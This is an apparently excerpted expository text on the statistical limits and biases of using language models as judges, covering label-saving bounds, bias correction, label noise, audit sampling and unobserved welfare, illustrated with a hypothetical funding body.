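Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, studied how well one language model can grade others. They used GPT-4's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which GPT-4 is 84 per cent accurate. With this key, they graded Claude Sonnet and two hypothetical models, made by correcting enough of Claude's mistakes to raise its accuracy by 5 and 10 per cent. The resulting scores ranked the models in the wrong order. In a more realistic test, they used a key from Llama 3 70B, which is 79 per cent accurate, to rank the ten best models from a public leaderboard, and the order was badly wrong.

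For example, suppose the judge answers 84 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and a second model answers the same 84 and six others correctly. The second model agrees with the judge on those 84 and on the ten that both get wrong, so it scores 94. A perfect model agrees with the judge on only 84, so it scores 84 and ranks lower. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake itself.

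The bias can differ greatly between models. A judge that agrees with the true grades 84 per cent of the time can overrate one model by 16 percentage points and underrate another by 16. Without further information, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 32 points, and the leading models usually differ by a few points at most.

Labels can remove these biases, but Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many labels a judge can save. For yes-or-no grades, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can use n labels to get a more precise estimate than n/(1 − ρ²) labels would give alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true grades at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that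 case, even unlimited judgements can at most double the effective number of labels.

The limit also applies to a fund that wants to know what share of its projects succeed. Suppose 90 per cent do, and a judge classifies 90 per cent of projects correctly. Even if the judge catches every failure, it also marks one project in ten as a failure when it succeeded, so half the projects it marks as failures are successes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true outcomes is then 0.44, and 100 labels used with the judge are as informative as 180 without it.

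A judge can save more true labels when checking the work is easier than doing it, because the judge can then be right more often than the evaluated model. In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no grades increased the saving, but not beyond a factor of two for the best models. Both judges and the models they judge are more accurate today, and the theorem depends on how their accuracy compares.

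### Reusing a correction

An analyst can also correct yes-or-no verdicts by using labels to estimate how often a judge accepts good answers and rejects bad ones, then solving for the true share of good answers. The judge described earlier accepts 90 per cent of good answers and rejects 80 per cent of bad ones, so the analyst would subtract 20 percentage points from the share of answers it accepts and divide the result by 0.7.

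Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that solving for the true share is less precise in large samples than subtracting the average error. With 100 labels, unlimited judgements and a true share of one half, their formulas give a standard error of 5.1 percentage points for solving and 3.8 for subtracting. The labels alone give 5.0, so solving would be slightly worse than ignoring the judge. The best weight reduces the standard error to 3.6. For scores that aren't yes-or-no, they also show that a curved correction can be even more precise if the average true value doesn't rise in a straight line with the score.

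Solving is attractive because an analyst can estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model, but this works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes about all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The raw verdicts of two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models put it 33 and 22 points behind. The confidence intervals for all four estimates excluded zero.

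Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. The weighted correction, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points, and most of the correction's intervals missed the true figure. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ widely.

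### Conditions for using a model's output

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out when researchers can rely on a language model's output. To predict an outcome, they must test the model on data that doesn't overlap with its training data. Otherwise the model may be repeating answers from its training data, and it will be less accurate on new cases. To measure something and then estimate an average or a relationship, they also need labels for a random sample, produced by a procedure they trust but find too expensive to apply to everything.

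For the second purpose, even small errors in a model can reverse the fund's conclusion if they vary with what the fund is studying. The bonus for polished reports did this when the fund compared two programmes. To compare rural projects with urban ones, the fund therefore needs to know the model's average error for each kind.

Ludwig and colleagues had several GPT models classify financial headlines and bills from the US Congress, using many prompts. They related the classifications to stock returns and to facts about the bills' sponsors. Changing the model or the prompt changed the size of the estimated relationships and sometimes reversed their sign. A researcher could therefore try prompts until one gave the desired result. Correcting the estimates with labels makes this much harder, because the corrected estimates are all estimates of the same quantity, whichever prompt is used.

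In simulations with 5,000 bills, 250 of them with human labels, the corrected estimates had almost no bias, and their 95 per cent intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time. The results were similar with 125 labels. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the labels alone. These simulations had many more labels than the smallest samples in which Mani and colleagues found that weighting does harm.

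The same conditions apply when a language model answers surveys in place of people. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that simulated respondents can make estimates from a small sample of real respondents more precise but can't replace that sample. An old published survey is a poor source of true values because the model may have been trained on the results.

### Noise and bias in the labels

Labels often come from people, who make mistakes and change their minds. The reliability of a set of labels is the share of their variance that would persist if the same people, or others like them, labelled everything again. If the noise in the labels is unrelated to the proxy,

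measured correlation = underlying correlation × √reliability

A score that correlates at 0.7 with the true values will correlate at only 0.49 with labels that have a reliability of 0.5. Averaging four independent labels per project raises the reliability to 0.8 and the measured correlation to 0.63. Even a perfect score can't correlate with the labels more strongly than the square root of their reliability. In the study of life stories, for example, people's repeated choices correlated at 0.49, so a perfect predictor of a person's settled preferences would correlate at only about 0.7 with a single choice.

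Random noise can therefore make a good proxy look worse than it is. A fund that measured a correlation of 0.49 and took it at face value would expect choosing by this score to recover about half the possible gain, but would actually recover about 70 per cent. The measured correlation is still the right one for calculating how many labels the proxy saves, because Chaganty and colleagues' formula for noisy judgements reduces to n/(1 − ρ²) with the measured correlation in place of ρ. In their data, people's disagreement about a summary's overall quality was as large as the variation in quality itself, so even a perfect automatic score could only have doubled the value of the labels. Asking people to edit the summaries and counting the changes gave much more consistent results, but raised the cost per summary from $0.15 to $0.40.

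A bias that the labels share with the proxy can make a bad proxy look good. Suppose labellers read project reports and add points for polish, which is uncorrelated with true value. If true values have a standard deviation of 20 points and the polish bonus has one of 15, the labels have a standard deviation of 25. A proxy that measured only polish would have no correlation with true value, but its correlation with the labels would be 15/25, or 0.6.

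Adjusting for reliability would make this worse. If all the labellers reward polish in the same way, they will agree with one another and reliability will look high. Correcting the average doesn't remove the bias either. If the labels are 10 points too high on average, the corrected estimate will be too, whereas random noise in the labels only widens its confidence interval.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much a proxy's measured correlation can depend on who provides the labels. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. A language model's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the experts' average and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Noise can't explain the difference, because both panels were reliable. For ratings of coherence, reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. The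 experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's did.

The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article being summarised but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they would be useless for comparing systems. But Narayanan doesn't conclude that the experts were right. The experts' agreement may be partly artificial, because they saw one another's first ratings before giving their second.

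*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) criticises researchers for adopting correlation with human judgement as the main test of LLM judges without examining what those judgements measure. It also warns that uncertain labels can inflate the correlation. Very consistent labels rule out label noise as the reason a judge disagrees with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so a judge that disagreed with them substantially was probably measuring something else.

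### What an audit should sample

An audit should include options that compete with one another. If the fund finances one project per country, it should label several projects in each of several countries and calculate the within-context correlation. If it compares two programmes, it needs labels from both, as Fiedler's example shows.

The sample should also include enough of the highest-scoring projects. A random sample of 100 from 10,000 projects contains, on average, one from the top 1 per cent, and has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The fund could instead label 50 of the top 100 projects and 50 of the other 9,900. Suppose the scores are too high by an average of 40 points in the top group and 10 points in the rest. A simple average of the 100 errors would be 25 points, far above the average error for all 10,000 projects. Weighting each group's average error by its share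 of the 10,000 projects gives the correct figure, 10.3 points.

Subtracting the population's average error from the winning score would still leave it about 30 points too high. Near the top, the average error among high scorers is more useful than a correlation. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges that decide whether two database entries describe the same thing. Their scores correlated with people's at 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but under some prompts at only 0.23 to 0.41 among the matching pairs. People had given nearly all of those pairs high scores, and this narrow range lowers a correlation even if the judges are good.

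Each group of people that the decision affects needs its own labels. If the model overvalues benefits to one group by 10 points and undervalues benefits to an equally large group by 10, the average error is zero, but an allocation between the two groups can still be badly wrong. Testing each group takes many labels. When errors have a standard deviation of 34.6 points, 50 labels give a group's average error to within about 10 points, so the model may still be biased by several points for a group that passes the test.

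Finally, the fund needs new labels after it starts optimising, because its old ones describe the projects it used to receive. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recommend testing the average error again for every new policy, period or group of users, and either recalibrating the scores or not reporting levels if the test fails. They used labels from one chatbot policy to convert a judge's scores into predicted true values, then checked the predictions on four other policies. The conversion worked for three, but its predictions were much too high for the fourth, which was instructed to be unhelpful.

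With labels for 5 per cent of 4,961 prompts, the method ranked 99 per cent of pairs of policies correctly. Confidence intervals based on the raw scores missed the true value in all 50 trials, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time. The "true" values were GPT-5's scores, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can reproduce an expensive judge's averages. It doesn't show that either judge matches people's judgements.

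Audit labels shouldn't be used for training or for choosing between prompts, for the same reason that the fund shouldn't measure its gain with the scores it used to choose.

### When nobody observes true welfare

All these methods treat the labels as true values. For welfare, the labels are usually another proxy, such as a survey answer, an expert's opinion or a choice. An audit then measures how well the score matches the labels, and the gap between the labels and welfare remains unknown. If everyone's welfare were 10 points lower than the labels imply, the audit could not detect it, because the scores and labels would be unchanged.

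An assumption about how closely the labels correlate with welfare can limit the uncertainty. If the score correlates with the labels at 0.9, and the labels correlate with welfare at 0.9, the score must correlate with welfare at 0.62 or more. If both figures are 0.7, the correlation between score and welfare could be as low as −0.02. But nobody can calculate the correlation between labels and welfare from data that don't include welfare, so that figure has to come from an argument about what the labels measure.

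Comparing several models or prompts can't replace labels. Ludwig and colleagues reject the assumption that the models' errors are independent, which would let one model check another, because the models learned from much the same text. Disagreement between models is still informative, because if two models give different values for the same project, at least one is wrong.

Some errors can be detected without any true values. If a valuation changes when the options swap places, or when a company's name changes, it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. People can also set requirements in advance, such as that a longer life in good health is worth more than a shorter one, and reject a model that violates them. But a model can pass every such test and still value everybody's health at half of what it is worth to them.

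Ludwig and colleagues distinguish a quantity that is expensive to measure from one for which nobody can describe a measurement they would trust. For the first, they recommend measuring a small sample. For the second, they suggest comparing a model's output with the judgements of researchers and experts, and using the disagreements to work out what the quantity should mean. A researcher could instead define the quantity as whatever a particular model outputs, which would make the estimates correct by definition. But if 60 per cent of models and prompts then implied that a policy helps people and 40 per cent implied that it harms them, nobody would have learned which is true.
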